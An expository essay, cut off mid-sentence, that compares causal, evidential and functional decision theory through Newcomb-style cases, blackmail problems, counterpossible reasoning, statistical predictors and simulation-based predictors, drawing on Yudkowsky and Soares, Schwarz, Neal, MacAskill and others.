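The buyer could escape only by being completely unpredictable. If the seller is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.40 in the boxes instead of $3. A CDT buyer still expects at least one box to contain $1.20 or more on average, but the one he takes contains $0.96 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that people playing rock-paper-scissors follow patterns that others can exploit, and that anyone with the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Even tossing a coin may not protect the buyer. If the seller can see the toss and then removes the money, tossing the coin causes a loss, so a CDT buyer will choose a box directly instead.

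A causal theorist might instead dismiss such cases as irrelevant, just as driving under water is an irrelevant test of a car. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT's supporters use Newcomb's problem, which is just as artificial, to show what is distinctive about their theory. A seller would also have a reason to set up this case, unlike a predictor who gives away a million dollars.

A more specific defence of Monday's payment is that CDT's advice also changes over time in Newcomb's problem. Causal theorists accept the change there because the agent loses her influence over the box once the prediction is made. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the prediction is already in place on both Monday and Tuesday, so nothing comparable happens between the two days. The only change is that the buyer stops treating his choice as something to forecast. This seems right, although a causal theorist who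 thinks that change is unavoidable in any decision can still accept the loss.

Others would modify the theory. One change is to have the buyer follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He then avoids paying $0.20, but he still buys a box on Tuesday. A more effective change is to let him use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for it. The first box is probably empty under one set and the second is probably empty under another, so he declines both. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is $1,000 better under every set. By the same rule, an agent in Damascus would buy Ahmed's coin, because it is worth $499,499 wherever Death is, whereas choosing either city without it may mean certain death.

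Solomon makes a related proposal for a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent can take one of two boxes or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expects her to take a box, he puts $100 in the other one; if he expects her to take the envelope, he puts $50 in each box. An ordinary CDT agent never takes the envelope, because whatever she believes about the prediction, she expects at least one box to be worth $50 or more. An agent who gives extra weight to bad outcomes may take it. With one such weighting and a 90% accurate predictor, Solomon calculates that the agent settles at about 85% confident that she will take the envelope. Solomon also shows that risk aversion makes no difference to Ahmed's coin, because by causal standards the coin is no safer than the two cities.

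Both changes respect dominance, so a causal theorist who adopts either can keep his dollar and still take both boxes, but he must still refuse to climb Olympus.

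## What the cases have in common

In every case so far where CDT and FDT disagree, someone has predicted the agent's choice or is running the same decision procedure as the agent. Examples can't establish that this is always true, but a short proof can. If the procedure's output affects the payoff only through the agent's act, the two theories rank her options the same way.

Yudkowsky and Soares state a similar condition without proving it. They say that CDT, FDT and EDT all agree when the act causes everything that correlates with it, apart from the decision procedure itself. CDT and FDT agree under a weaker condition. In Nozick's example about choosing a career, the man's choice correlates with who his father is, which he cannot affect, so the stronger condition fails. CDT and FDT both still recommend graduate school, but EDT does not.

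### The proof

Take the variables PROCEDURE, ACT and PAYOFF from the umbrella diagram, with *V* for the value of PAYOFF. A route is a chain of arrows that one can follow forwards, and no route leads back to its starting point. Suppose that ACT always matches PROCEDURE, and that every route from PROCEDURE to PAYOFF passes through ACT. Then for any act *a*,

$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{PROCEDURE}=a)) = \mathbb{E}(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{ACT}=a))$$

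The proof relies on one part of the definition of an intervention in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023). After an intervention on one variable, every other variable still depends in the same way on the variables with arrows into it. We can treat each chance event, such as the weather, as a variable with no arrows into it, so that the value of every other variable follows from the variables that point to it.

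1. Suppose that all the chance events have turned out in some particular way. Neither intervention changes them.
2. Both interventions make ACT equal to *a*. One does so directly, and the other does so because ACT matches PROCEDURE.
3. Call a variable relevant if it is PAYOFF, or if some route leads from it to PAYOFF without touching ACT. By assumption, PROCEDURE is not relevant.
4. Every arrow into a relevant variable comes from ACT or from another relevant variable. If it came from anywhere else, that starting point would have a route to PAYOFF that avoids ACT, and so would be relevant after all.
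5. Now work out the relevant variables in the order of the arrows. Each has the same inputs under both interventions, so it has the same value. PAYOFF is one of them.
6. The payoff is therefore the same however the chance events turn out, and so is its average.

The proof still holds when PROCEDURE and PAYOFF have a common cause. A gene might directly affect both, but PROCEDURE does not affect the gene, even indirectly, so both interventions leave the gene unchanged.

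The assumption that ACT always matches PROCEDURE is stricter than necessary. Suppose the agent has two options and her hand slips to the other one 1% of the time, independently of anything else that matters. The difference in expected utility between her options under FDT is then 0.98 times the difference under CDT, so both theories favor the same option.

### When she has seen something first

Only a CDT agent conditions on an observation *x*, so the two theories' values can differ even when their advice does not. Here the condition must also cover what the agent sees. No route from her procedure's output for the input *x* may reach either the payoff or the observation without first passing through the act. Let *k* be the probability of seeing *x*. Then

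$$\text{FDT value of } a = k \times (\text{CDT value of } a) + c$$

where *c* is what the cases with other observations contribute. In those cases her procedure uses a different output, so *c* is the same for every *a*. When she does see *x*, the six steps apply as before. *k* doesn't depend on *a* either, and it is above zero because she has in fact seen *x*. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding the same constant cannot change their order.

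Suppose that half of all mornings are cloudy, and that it rains on 60% of cloudy mornings and never on clear ones. On a cloudy morning, a CDT agent assigns −1 to carrying her umbrella and −6 to leaving it at home. An FDT agent who leaves hers at home on clear mornings assigns −0.5 to carrying it on cloudy ones and −3 to leaving it, so both agents carry their umbrellas when it is cloudy.

Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation for the smoking lesion has the same form. In their version, the lesion determines which of two procedures controls the agent. She assigns probability *p* to being controlled by the procedure she is calculating with. The expected value of smoking exceeds that of not smoking by $1,000 under CDT and by *p* × $1,000 under FDT.

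The proof also requires a diagram without loops, and some ways of describing a forecast create one. Suppose the predictor with the transparent boxes forecasts whether the agent will actually take one box. An agent who takes one box if she sees that it is empty, and both boxes if she sees that it is full, would then make either forecast false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the forecast depend on her decision rule, for instance on what she would do if she saw a full box. Her rule exists before she sees anything, so no loop arises.

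CDT and FDT can therefore disagree only if the procedure's output affects the payoff, or what the agent sees, other than through her act. This requires something that depends on the output itself, such as a prediction, a simulation or a copy.

### Why a route around the act is not enough

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes gains $1,000 directly. If the predictor's accuracy is *r*, the route through the forecast gives one-boxing an advantage of (2*r* − 1) × $1,000,000. At an accuracy of 0.5003 this advantage is only $600, so FDT agents take both boxes, as CDT agents do. The route still exists, but its effect is too small to change the decision. Two blackmail cases show that what the route leads to also matters.

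In the first, XOR blackmail, an agent has heard a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what the agent would do if she received a certain letter. He sends it only if exactly one of the following holds, and the letter explains this:

- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter.
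- She has termites, and she will not pay.

("XOR" is the logician's name for "one or the other but not both".) The predictor never errs, and the letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be a sign that she has no termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. Under CDT, the probability of termites is the same whichever act she considers, so paying only loses $1,000. An FDT agent compares policies, with *t* as the probability of termites before any letter comes:

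- Pay on receiving the letter: −1,000,000*t* − 1,000(1 − *t*)
- Refuse on receiving it: −1,000,000*t*

The case comes from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), where the victim is a program that trades shares. The program assigns a 0.4% chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the predictor demands $100 million. On average, a program that refuses loses $600,000 and one that pays loses $100.2 million.

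In this case, the output of the agent's procedure has effects that don't go through her act, since it affects the forecast, which affects whether she gets a letter. But the letter doesn't affect the house, and it can affect her finances only by giving her an occasion to pay.

CDT and FDT agents still disagree about what would have happened if they had acted differently. Suppose an agent has termites, receives the letter and refuses to pay. If she follows CDT, she thinks the letter would still have come if she had paid, which means that a predictor who never errs would have erred. If she follows FDT, she thinks no letter would have come if she had paid. Agents can disagree about such hypotheticals and still agree about what to do.

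In mechanical blackmail, discussed earlier with Parfit's hitchhiker, a program will publish a secret unless the agent pays. Once the program is running, a CDT agent pays, while an FDT agent refuses as long as the blackmailer wrongly expects payment less than 0.1% of the time. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she would pay. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded.) Unlike the letter about termites, the program itself does damage, and whether it runs depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns.

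The threshold is the demand divided by the damage, here $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. In Soares and Fallenstein's original version, the blackmailer demands $100 million and threatens damage of $150 million, so an FDT agent would refuse even if he wrongly threatened more than half of the people like her. If he demanded $1 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000, she would refuse only if he wrongly threatened fewer than one in a million people like her. In a comment on *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader objected that an FDT agent does pay a fallible blackmailer when the demand is small enough. Schwarz answered that she would still refuse to pay the $1 if the blackmailer were reliable enough. Both are right. If the blackmailer threatened everyone, whatever he expected them to do, her decision procedure would affect the outcome only through her act, and she would pay.

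### How the cases differ

The table compares the main cases, with predictors accurate enough for the theories' usual verdicts:

| Case | Who models or shares her procedure | When | What she knows when choosing | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | A predictor | Before she chooses | Not the forecast | Two boxes | One box |
| Transparent boxes, both full | A predictor | Before she chooses | The forecast | Two boxes | One box |
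| Twin dilemma | Her twin, who runs it too | At any time | Not the twin's choice | Defect | Cooperate |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | The driver, who reads her face | Before the ride | That he believed her | Refuse | Pay |
| Death in Damascus | Death | Weeks before | Not which city | No stable answer | Stay |
| XOR blackmail | The writer of the letter | Before the letter | That the letter came | Refuse | Refuse |
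| Mechanical blackmail | The blackmailer | Before the program starts | That he expected payment | Pay | Refuse |
| Bomb | A predictor who simulates her | Long before | The forecast | Right box | Left box |

Timing makes no difference by itself. The twin could choose an hour before the agent or an hour after, as long as neither choice affects the other. The agent's knowledge matters more. In some cases the theories disagree only because an FDT agent doesn't condition on what she has seen, and in others only because she accepts logical arrows.

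MacDermott and colleagues separate these features by constructing theories that have only one of them. An agent who follows what they call updateless CDT chooses a decision rule without conditioning on observations, but uses only causal arrows. She takes one box whether or not she can see inside, yet defects against her twin. An agent who follows "updateful" FDT uses logical arrows but conditions on observations. She cooperates with her twin and takes one box when she can't see inside, but takes both when she can see that they are full.

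These results show that the predictor and the twin are related to the agent's decision rule in different ways. If a predictor has studied the rule, his forecast depends on it causally, because the rule existed first and influenced the forecast. The twin's rule does not depend causally on the agent's. Both rules came from the same source, so the twin's choice depends only logically on the agent's output.

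A predictor can be like the twin in this respect. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher copies a program's original code. The program then has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay a blackmailer. Afterwards, the researcher decides whether to threaten it, using the copy to work out whether it has rewritten itself. What the program does now has no causal effect on what the copy would do, so even an updateless CDT agent sees no reason to rewrite itself, and it pays. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory under which the program would rewrite itself because the copy would reason the same way.

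Copies can matter even when nobody is trying to predict or exploit anyone. In reply to another reader, Schwarz described three pilots who control a plane by majority vote and all know that they reason from the same data. The plane should divert to the nearest airport if cosmic rays have affected one of them, and otherwise it should fly on. A pilot's vote changes the outcome only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that cosmic rays have affected one of them. Voting to divert therefore seems at least as good as voting to fly on, whatever the others do, so three CDT pilots always divert. Schwarz called this perplexing at first glance and thought such a case would be relatively easy to set up. An FDT pilot would treat the three votes as one decision and vote to fly on if the risk from cosmic rays was small.

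It can also be unclear whether a route exists. In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "no children", the man would probably not exist. According to Schwarz, FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent would. One reader replied that the two men faced different problems, because the father's existence didn't depend on his choice in the way the son's does. Schwarz answered that the son needs only some reason to believe that they faced the same problem. The dispute depends on whether changing the procedure's output for the son would also change it for the father, and FDT has no agreed way to settle that.

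### Reasoning about impossible outputs

The proof takes the arrows as given. For CDT, experiments can establish them. MacDermott and colleagues describe how, in principle, an experimenter could find agents similar to the one who is choosing, randomly assign them acts in a way no predictor could foresee, and record what happens. No experiment of this kind can make a mathematical function give a different output. MacDermott and colleagues call the lack of any substitute for such experiments FDT's "epistemic problem".

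More data would not resolve the difficulty, because if the agent's procedure returns "one-box" for some input, its returning "two-box" for that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equalling 3159. Philosophers call a conditional about what would follow from something impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

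Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that FDT can do without one. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction, and by the usual rules anything follows from a contradiction. An FDT agent who reasoned this way could conclude that if her procedure returned "two-box", box B would be empty, and also that it would contain a million dollars or a round square.

He also worries that her probabilities would no longer be coherent. While imagining the false output, she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic. But basic arithmetic may entail that the output is false, so she would be certain of some facts and also of something that contradicts them. This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim that Joyce's theorem about expected utility covers FDT, and the theorem assumes coherent probabilities.

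Schwarz also asks whether an agent who imagines her procedure returning a different act for this problem should hold fixed what it returns for other problems. If not, FDT might recommend an act here because of the advantages of a different act in another problem. Neal's example of the conscientious voter raises the same question about what a procedure returns for liberals and for conservatives.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also has to answer only specific questions, such as how this predictor's forecast would change if her procedure returned something else, so she doesn't need a general theory of the impossible.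 People answer similar questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

The comparison with mathematicians helps an agent more before she has worked out what her procedure returns than after. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT agent is almost certain that she will take one box.

They add that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world, a CDT agent can perform only one act, yet she compares several. But the past and the laws of nature rule out the other acts without making them mathematically contradictory, and one can describe a consistent world in which she performs one of them. Schwarz also rejects their claim that a CDT agent imagines her body acting against her own decision function. When he considers what would happen if an agent took one box, he imagines that her decision function returned "one-box"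 and that the prediction stayed the same.

The agent could try to avoid this problem by imagining that she used a different procedure, rather than that the same procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this helps, because the predictor forecast what her actual procedure would do. She must still imagine him forecasting as though her actual procedure behaved like the different one.

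Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, is more optimistic, although he is a causal theorist. He points out that "the output of my procedure" has two readings. It can mean the output of the particular function the agent actually uses, which could not have had a different output, or the output of whichever function she uses, which could have been different because she could have used another function. On the second reading, she supposes nothing impossible when she imagines a different output. Kocurek argues that an agent needs the first reading only if she is certain which function she uses and would stay certain while imagining a different output. Hardly any human is in that position, though an artificial agent that can read its own source code might be.

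Kocurek says that the second reading still gives FDT's verdicts in Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Death in Damascus. He doesn't discuss the twin dilemma, where the reading seems to give less support to FDT's verdict. If the agent had used a different function, a predictor who had studied her would have studied that function instead. But this doesn't imply that her twin would also have used a different function, especially if the twin had arrived at the same procedure independently, like the aliens who built their own calculator.

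For agents who do need the first reading, Kocurek argues that philosophers already have several workable accounts of counterpossibles. His own treats an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. A theorist can then describe her probabilities from outside in ordinary logic, where they remain coherent. He concedes that context must determine which changes of meaning are reasonable, and that in this sense the problem remains. An FDT agent would still need to know which changes of meaning alter the predictor's forecast along with her own output, and this is the same question as which arrows belong in her diagram.

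MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT may be a good enough substitute for FDT. An agent who follows it chooses the decision rule that would be the best news, without first conditioning on what she has seen. She needs only ordinary probabilities, which she could estimate by watching similar agents. She takes one box, cooperates with her twin and refuses to pay in XOR blackmail. MacDermott and colleagues say that her choices seem to differ from an FDT agent's only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But ordinary probabilities don't distinguish a forecast based on the agent's procedure from one based on a trait that is only correlated with it, and only the first kind gives an FDT agent a reason to take one box.

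## Predictors that rely on statistics about groups

A predictor can do well in Newcomb's problem without knowing how anyone reasons. If he has found that tall people who never studied philosophy usually take one box, he can put the million in box B for every such person. Yudkowsky and Soares instead assume that the predictor builds a representation of the agent, such as a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation, and bases his forecast on that. Such a forecast depends on what the agent's decision procedure returns, but it is much less clear that a forecast based on her height and education does.

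### Forecasting from categories

Neal describes how such a predictor could work by ordinary means. He sorts people by facts he can check, such as whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall, and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. These four facts give 16 categories. Taking a philosophy course may well influence the choice. Height probably doesn't, but it can still help him predict the choice, for instance because shorter people are more often women.

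He also needs to know how often the people in each category take one box. He can't rely on asking them, because their answers to a hypothetical question may not match what they would do. So he falsely tells a first group that his forecasts have a certain accuracy, bribes others to confirm it, and records the group's choices. If the results would let him reach the accuracy he claimed, he can start making real forecasts and tell later participants the truth. If not, he tries a lower figure on a new group.

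Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. One-boxers then make up 4% + 11% = 15% of the population. If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, he is right about 11/15 of the one-boxers (73%) and 76/85 of the two-boxers (89%). He can make these two accuracies equal by also forecasting one-boxing for a random 13.9% of the first category. He is then right about 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers, the highest equal accuracy these categories allow.

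Neal thinks it practically certain that real biographical facts would allow predictions good enough for EDT and CDT to disagree. He also discusses a 1992 experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They told 40 people that a program had predicted their choice in a small Newcomb problem from their earlier choices in prisoner's dilemmas, and 65% took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule based on those earlier choices would have correctly predicted 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

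### What the agent must not know

An agent who knows which group the predictor puts her in, and how members of that group tend to choose, no longer faces Newcomb's problem. Neal discusses a story in which a predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all her classmates favour two boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that box B is almost certainly empty. Her choice gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so an EDT agent in her place would take both boxes.

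In the numerical example, someone who knows that she is in the first category, and knows how the predictor treats it, gives a full box a probability of 0.139 whatever she does. But she may not know her category, especially if it depends on something like brain volume. In that case her choice is evidence of which category she is in:

- If she takes one box, she is in the second category with probability 11/15. The box is full with probability 11/15 + (4/15 × 0.139) = 0.77.
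- If she takes both, she is in the first category with probability 76/85. The box is empty with probability 76/85 × 0.861 = 0.77.

She should therefore be 77% confident in the forecast whichever choice she makes, as Newcomb's problem requires.

She might instead know her category but not how its members choose, in which case her own choice is evidence of theirs. Neal calculates what she should believe if the predictor is 70% accurate and she starts with no idea how common one-boxing is in either category. If the two categories are the same size, she should be 70% confident that the forecast is correct. If they contain 80% and 20% of the population, she should be about 72% confident if she is in the larger category and 63% if she is in the smaller.

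She also has private knowledge, such as a headache that began while she was thinking. In one of Neal's examples, a trait she shares with only a fifth of people lowers her confidence to 56%. EDT still recommends one box, but her confidence no longer equals the predictor's overall accuracy, as Neal's condition requires. A predictor can reduce this difficulty by keeping his categories secret.

### What an FDT agent does

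When an FDT agent imagines a different output from her procedure, her brain volume and birthplace stay the same. If the predictor's table also stays the same, so does the forecast. An agent who doesn't know her category gives a full box a probability of about 0.8 × 0.139 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.311 in both scenarios:

- One-box: about $311,000
- Two-box: about $312,000

An FDT agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does, because the forecast does not depend on her decision procedure. An EDT agent takes one box because, with a predictor that is 77% accurate, the expected payoff is $770,000 for taking one box and $231,000 for taking both.

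That conclusion assumes the table doesn't depend on her procedure, but the table might. It records the choices of people who believed they faced her problem. If some of them used her procedure, their choices depended on its output, and so did the table.

### One forecast for everyone

The effect of such people is easiest to see in what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, where everyone receives the same forecast. The predictor estimates what share of a population would take one box. He fills every box if the share is above half and leaves them all empty if it is below. In Neal's example, the population is the adults of Toronto. A participant has good evidence that the share is either 80% or 20%, but she has no idea which, and she considers herself typical.

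She starts by giving each possibility a probability of one half. If she takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are the majority, and so that her box is full, becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

By the same calculation, if she takes both boxes, box B is empty with probability 0.8. An EDT agent values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000.

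Yet every two-boxer in Toronto leaves with $1,000 more than every one-boxer, whether the boxes are full or empty. Across many such cities, one-boxers would be richer on average, but only because most of them would live in cities where the boxes were full. Neal concludes that the participant should take both boxes.

An FDT agent's answer depends on how many Torontonians share her procedure. Suppose 80% of the city one-boxes, including her and everyone who shares her procedure. If their procedure had returned "two-box" and everyone else had chosen as before, the share of one-boxers would have fallen below half only if her group made up more than 30% of the city. In that case, her procedure's output decides the forecast for the whole city. If the group is smaller, her output doesn't affect the forecast and she should take both boxes. She doesn't know the group's size, but one-boxing costs her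 only $1,000 and might gain her $1,000,000, so she should take one box if she thinks the chance that her procedure's output decides the forecast is greater than one in a thousand.

This threshold is low, and whether she meets it depends on what counts as sharing a procedure. She can be almost sure that too few people share hers if only those who have studied FDT count, but not if anyone who finds the same simple argument persuasive counts.

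### From the smoking lesion to two boxes

Neal expects some readers to take one box even in Toronto. To persuade them, he returns to the lesion that causes both a love of smoking and a fatal lung cancer, where smoking itself is harmless, because he thinks nearly everyone accepts causal reasoning in that case. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, 99% of people with the lesion get the cancer, compared with 1% of those without it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't observe whether she has the lesion.

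A CDT agent smokes, but an EDT agent seems to have a reason not to, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Evidential theorists often reply with the "tickle defence". The agent can feel her craving for a cigarette, and from that she can already infer that she probably has the lesion. Smoking gives her no further evidence, so she may as well smoke.

Neal changes the story so that this reply no longer works. Everyone now wants to smoke and has the same beliefs about it, and the lesion instead inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. There is no craving to indicate the lesion, so the decision to smoke is itself evidence of it. Neal thinks the agent should still smoke. If an EDT agent could first pay a small sum to find out whether she has the lesion, she would pay, and then smoke whatever the answer was. Neal finds this clearly irrational.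 Ahmed has replied to a similar argument about Newcomb's problem that the agent faces a different problem once she has the information, because her act is no longer evidence of anything she doesn't know.

Neal argues that forecasts based on categories of people have the same structure as the smoking lesion case, with more complicated causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The agent doesn't know what connects her choice with the forecast. It might be her religion, her genes or a book that many of her neighbours have also read. Neal says that if she knew the connection, she would see that taking both boxes was better, just as smoking is better for someone who knows about the lesion. Since this is true of every possible connection, he concludes, she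 should take both boxes even without knowing the real one.

An FDT agent can accept most of this argument. She smokes in both versions of the story because her output doesn't affect the lesion, even if the lesion affects which procedure she has. She also takes both boxes if the connection is a gene or a religious upbringing. But the connection could also be that the townspeople in the predictor's records reasoned as she is reasoning now. Neal would treat this shared reasoning as another common cause to hold fixed. A functional theorist denies that the agent can hold the conclusion of that reasoning fixed while she is still working it out, so Neal's claim about every possible connection assumes CDT in this case.

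### Binding oneself early

Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent can't both take one box and smoke. In each case, something her act doesn't affect determines whether she gets the million, and she chooses only whether to take a sure $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a test from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, which shows that the cases differ even by causal standards.

A CDT agent receives two offers to bind herself. The first would make her take one box and would take effect before the predictor makes his forecast. The second would make her refuse to smoke and would take effect before the cancer spreads. She accepts the first because it affects the forecast, but she rejects the second because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without changing her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to the predictor's model of her, since the lesion contains no such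 model.

By this test, a predictor who uses categories resembles the lesion. If he looks only at brain volume and birthplace, a commitment to take one box would cost the agent $1,000 and have no effect on his forecast, even if she made it years ahead. She might do better to change her category, for instance by dropping her philosophy course if he usually leaves the box empty for philosophy students.

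The test can't detect every kind of dependence that matters to an FDT agent. If her twin wouldn't know about it, a CDT agent would see no point in binding herself to cooperate, yet an FDT agent cooperates in the same situation. Binding herself also wouldn't change the forecast in Toronto if the predictor had already taken his sample, even if 40% of the city shared her procedure. So although a CDT agent's willingness to bind herself shows that the prediction responds to what she will do, her refusal doesn't show that the prediction is independent of her procedure.

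### When an indicator becomes a model

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running anything like the agent's decision procedure. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor might check only the agent's nationality. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for adopting the theory.

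Several readers replied that two-boxing is correct in this case. If the predictor always leaves the box empty for the English, an English agent who knows this gains nothing by taking one box, and even an EDT agent would take both. This reply works only for agents who know their category. In the earlier example, 77% of one-boxers find the million, compared with 23% of two-boxers, yet an FDT agent still takes both boxes. To defend that choice, a functional theorist must argue, as causal theorists do about the original problem, that the agent would have been no richer with one box.

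Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, suggested that functional theorists should distinguish "functional" Newcomb problems from merely "evidential" ones, and perhaps one-box only in the first kind. He conceded that FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes more often than he would like, but he doubted that a forecast from nationality must be purely evidential. Suppose one Scot in ten grew up with the same fairy tale as the agent, and it shaped how they all reason about the boxes. If she had chosen differently, they might have too, which would have changed the share of Scots who take one box by ten percentage points. This could reverse a forecast based on a majority of 55%, but not one based on a majority of 80%.

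MacAskill also argues that FDT requires a sharp line between statistical regularities and predictions, and that no such line exists. He imagines a physical condition, like the lesion, that makes people take one box and also causes money to be in the box. An FDT agent takes both boxes. If the condition leads to the money being there only because another person examines the condition and puts the money in, MacAskill presumes that FDT would recommend one box, because somebody is making a prediction. But there are many cases in between, in which this person only partly understands what the condition shows. The condition could also become more complex in small steps until it was a working model of the agent. At some step, a tiny physical change would reverse FDT's recommendation.

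An employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked when they wrote their paper, questioned the first series of cases in a comment on the post. The employee argued that a person who merely examines the condition still relies on something that comes before the agent's decision and doesn't depend on it, so an FDT agent would take both boxes in every case in the series. This seems right, because adding a person to the chain doesn't by itself make the forecast depend on what the agent's decision procedure returns.

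The second series is harder because it ends with a working model, so FDT's recommendation must change somewhere. Demski and others replied that gradual changes often reverse a decision. A traveller choosing between two hotels will switch when the price of one rises just above that of the other, but she is almost indifferent at that point, so the switch makes little difference to her. MacAskill's objection would be much stronger if a tiny change turned a slight advantage for two-boxing into a huge advantage for one-boxing.

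Whether it does depends on whether subjunctive dependence comes in degrees. Suppose that the predictor consults a perfect model of the agent with probability *s* and otherwise goes by her nationality. Under FDT, one-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*s* − 1,000 more than two-boxing:

| Probability that he uses the model | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|
| 0 | −$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | −$500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
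| 0.002 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $999,000 |

The recommendation changes at 0.001, where the two options are equally good. If dependence were all or nothing, the advantage could jump at a single step, from −$1,000 to $979,000 with a 99% accurate predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares allow for weaker dependence, but the calculator in their example does the right sum, even if a cosmic ray occasionally changes a digit. MacAskill's series includes processes that run without error but only partly resemble the agent's reasoning. An FDT agent could assign a probability that such a process would still match her output if that output were different, and the values she assigns to her options would then change smoothly here too. But she has no agreed method for choosing this probability, and a difference of one in a thousand is enough to change her decision.

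### Which function a system computes

MacAskill's other objection applies even to a predictor who runs a full simulation. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one whose answers look the same, except that the foreign one shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means "negative" abroad too, the foreign calculator reverses the sign of each answer, so the two compute different functions. If it means "positive" there, they compute the same function in different notations. MacAskill thinks no further fact settles which description is correct. If he is right, whether the predictor ran the agent's procedure depends on how one chooses to read the symbols, and so does FDT's recommendation.

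One reader replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. An agent may conclude "two-box" while her simulation concludes "deux boîtes", but the two conclusions still correspond. This answers the calculator example because, under either reading of the minus sign, both displays depend on the same sum and would be different if its answer were different. The agent needs to know whether the box would be full, and that doesn't depend on the notation.

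The reply doesn't remove the more general difficulty. On many accounts of computation, a physical system computes a function if one can match its states to the steps of the calculation. With enough freedom in the matching, almost any complicated system computes many functions. MacAskill suggests that some part of the American economy might happen to match an FDT agent's procedure. If she imagined the procedure giving a different output, she would have to imagine a different economy too, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice between the boxes.

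Demski agreed that a good account of computation must rule this out and that functional theorists don't yet have one. He thought other questions require such an account anyway, since whether an organism is suffering may depend on what its brain computes. He also suggested the dependence might be partly subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian. FDT's advice would then depend on the agent's model of her situation, much as CDT's advice depends on her beliefs about causes. But two FDT agents with the same evidence could disagree about whether to take one box, and there would be no agreed way to say which was mistaken.

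In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz suggests that the agent could ask what would happen if she were the kind of agent who takes one box, a supposition that doesn't mention functions. Like Kocurek's second reading, this avoids supposing anything impossible, but she would still have to decide what else about her would be different. If one-boxers are more often Scottish, she might suppose that she would probably be Scottish too. She would then take one box for the same reason that an EDT agent refuses to smoke. If she keeps her nationality fixed but lets the predictor's model of her change, she again needs a way to tell a model from a mere indicator.

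## Predictors that simulate the agent

A predictor who can simulate the agent's mind could show the simulation two simulated boxes and fill the real box B only if the simulation takes box B alone. He would not need statistics about people like her. This might give even a CDT agent a reason to take one box, because she could not tell whether she was the person or the simulation.

### A causal reason to take one box

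*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, gives the order of events:

1. The predictor scans the agent and starts a simulation of her.
2. The simulated agent believes that she is a real person facing Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor has already made his forecast.
3. She chooses. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the real box B if she takes one box, and nothing if she takes both.
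4. The real agent comes to the real boxes and makes her own choice.

No cause here comes after its effect. The simulated agent's choice determines what is in box B, and the real agent's choice does not. But an agent in front of two boxes cannot tell whether she is at step 3 or step 4. Suppose that she gives each a probability of one half, and that in either case she wants the real person to get as much money as possible. If she is the simulation, taking one box instead of two gains the real person $1,000,000. If she is the real person, it costs her $1,000. By causal standards, the advantage of one-boxing is therefore

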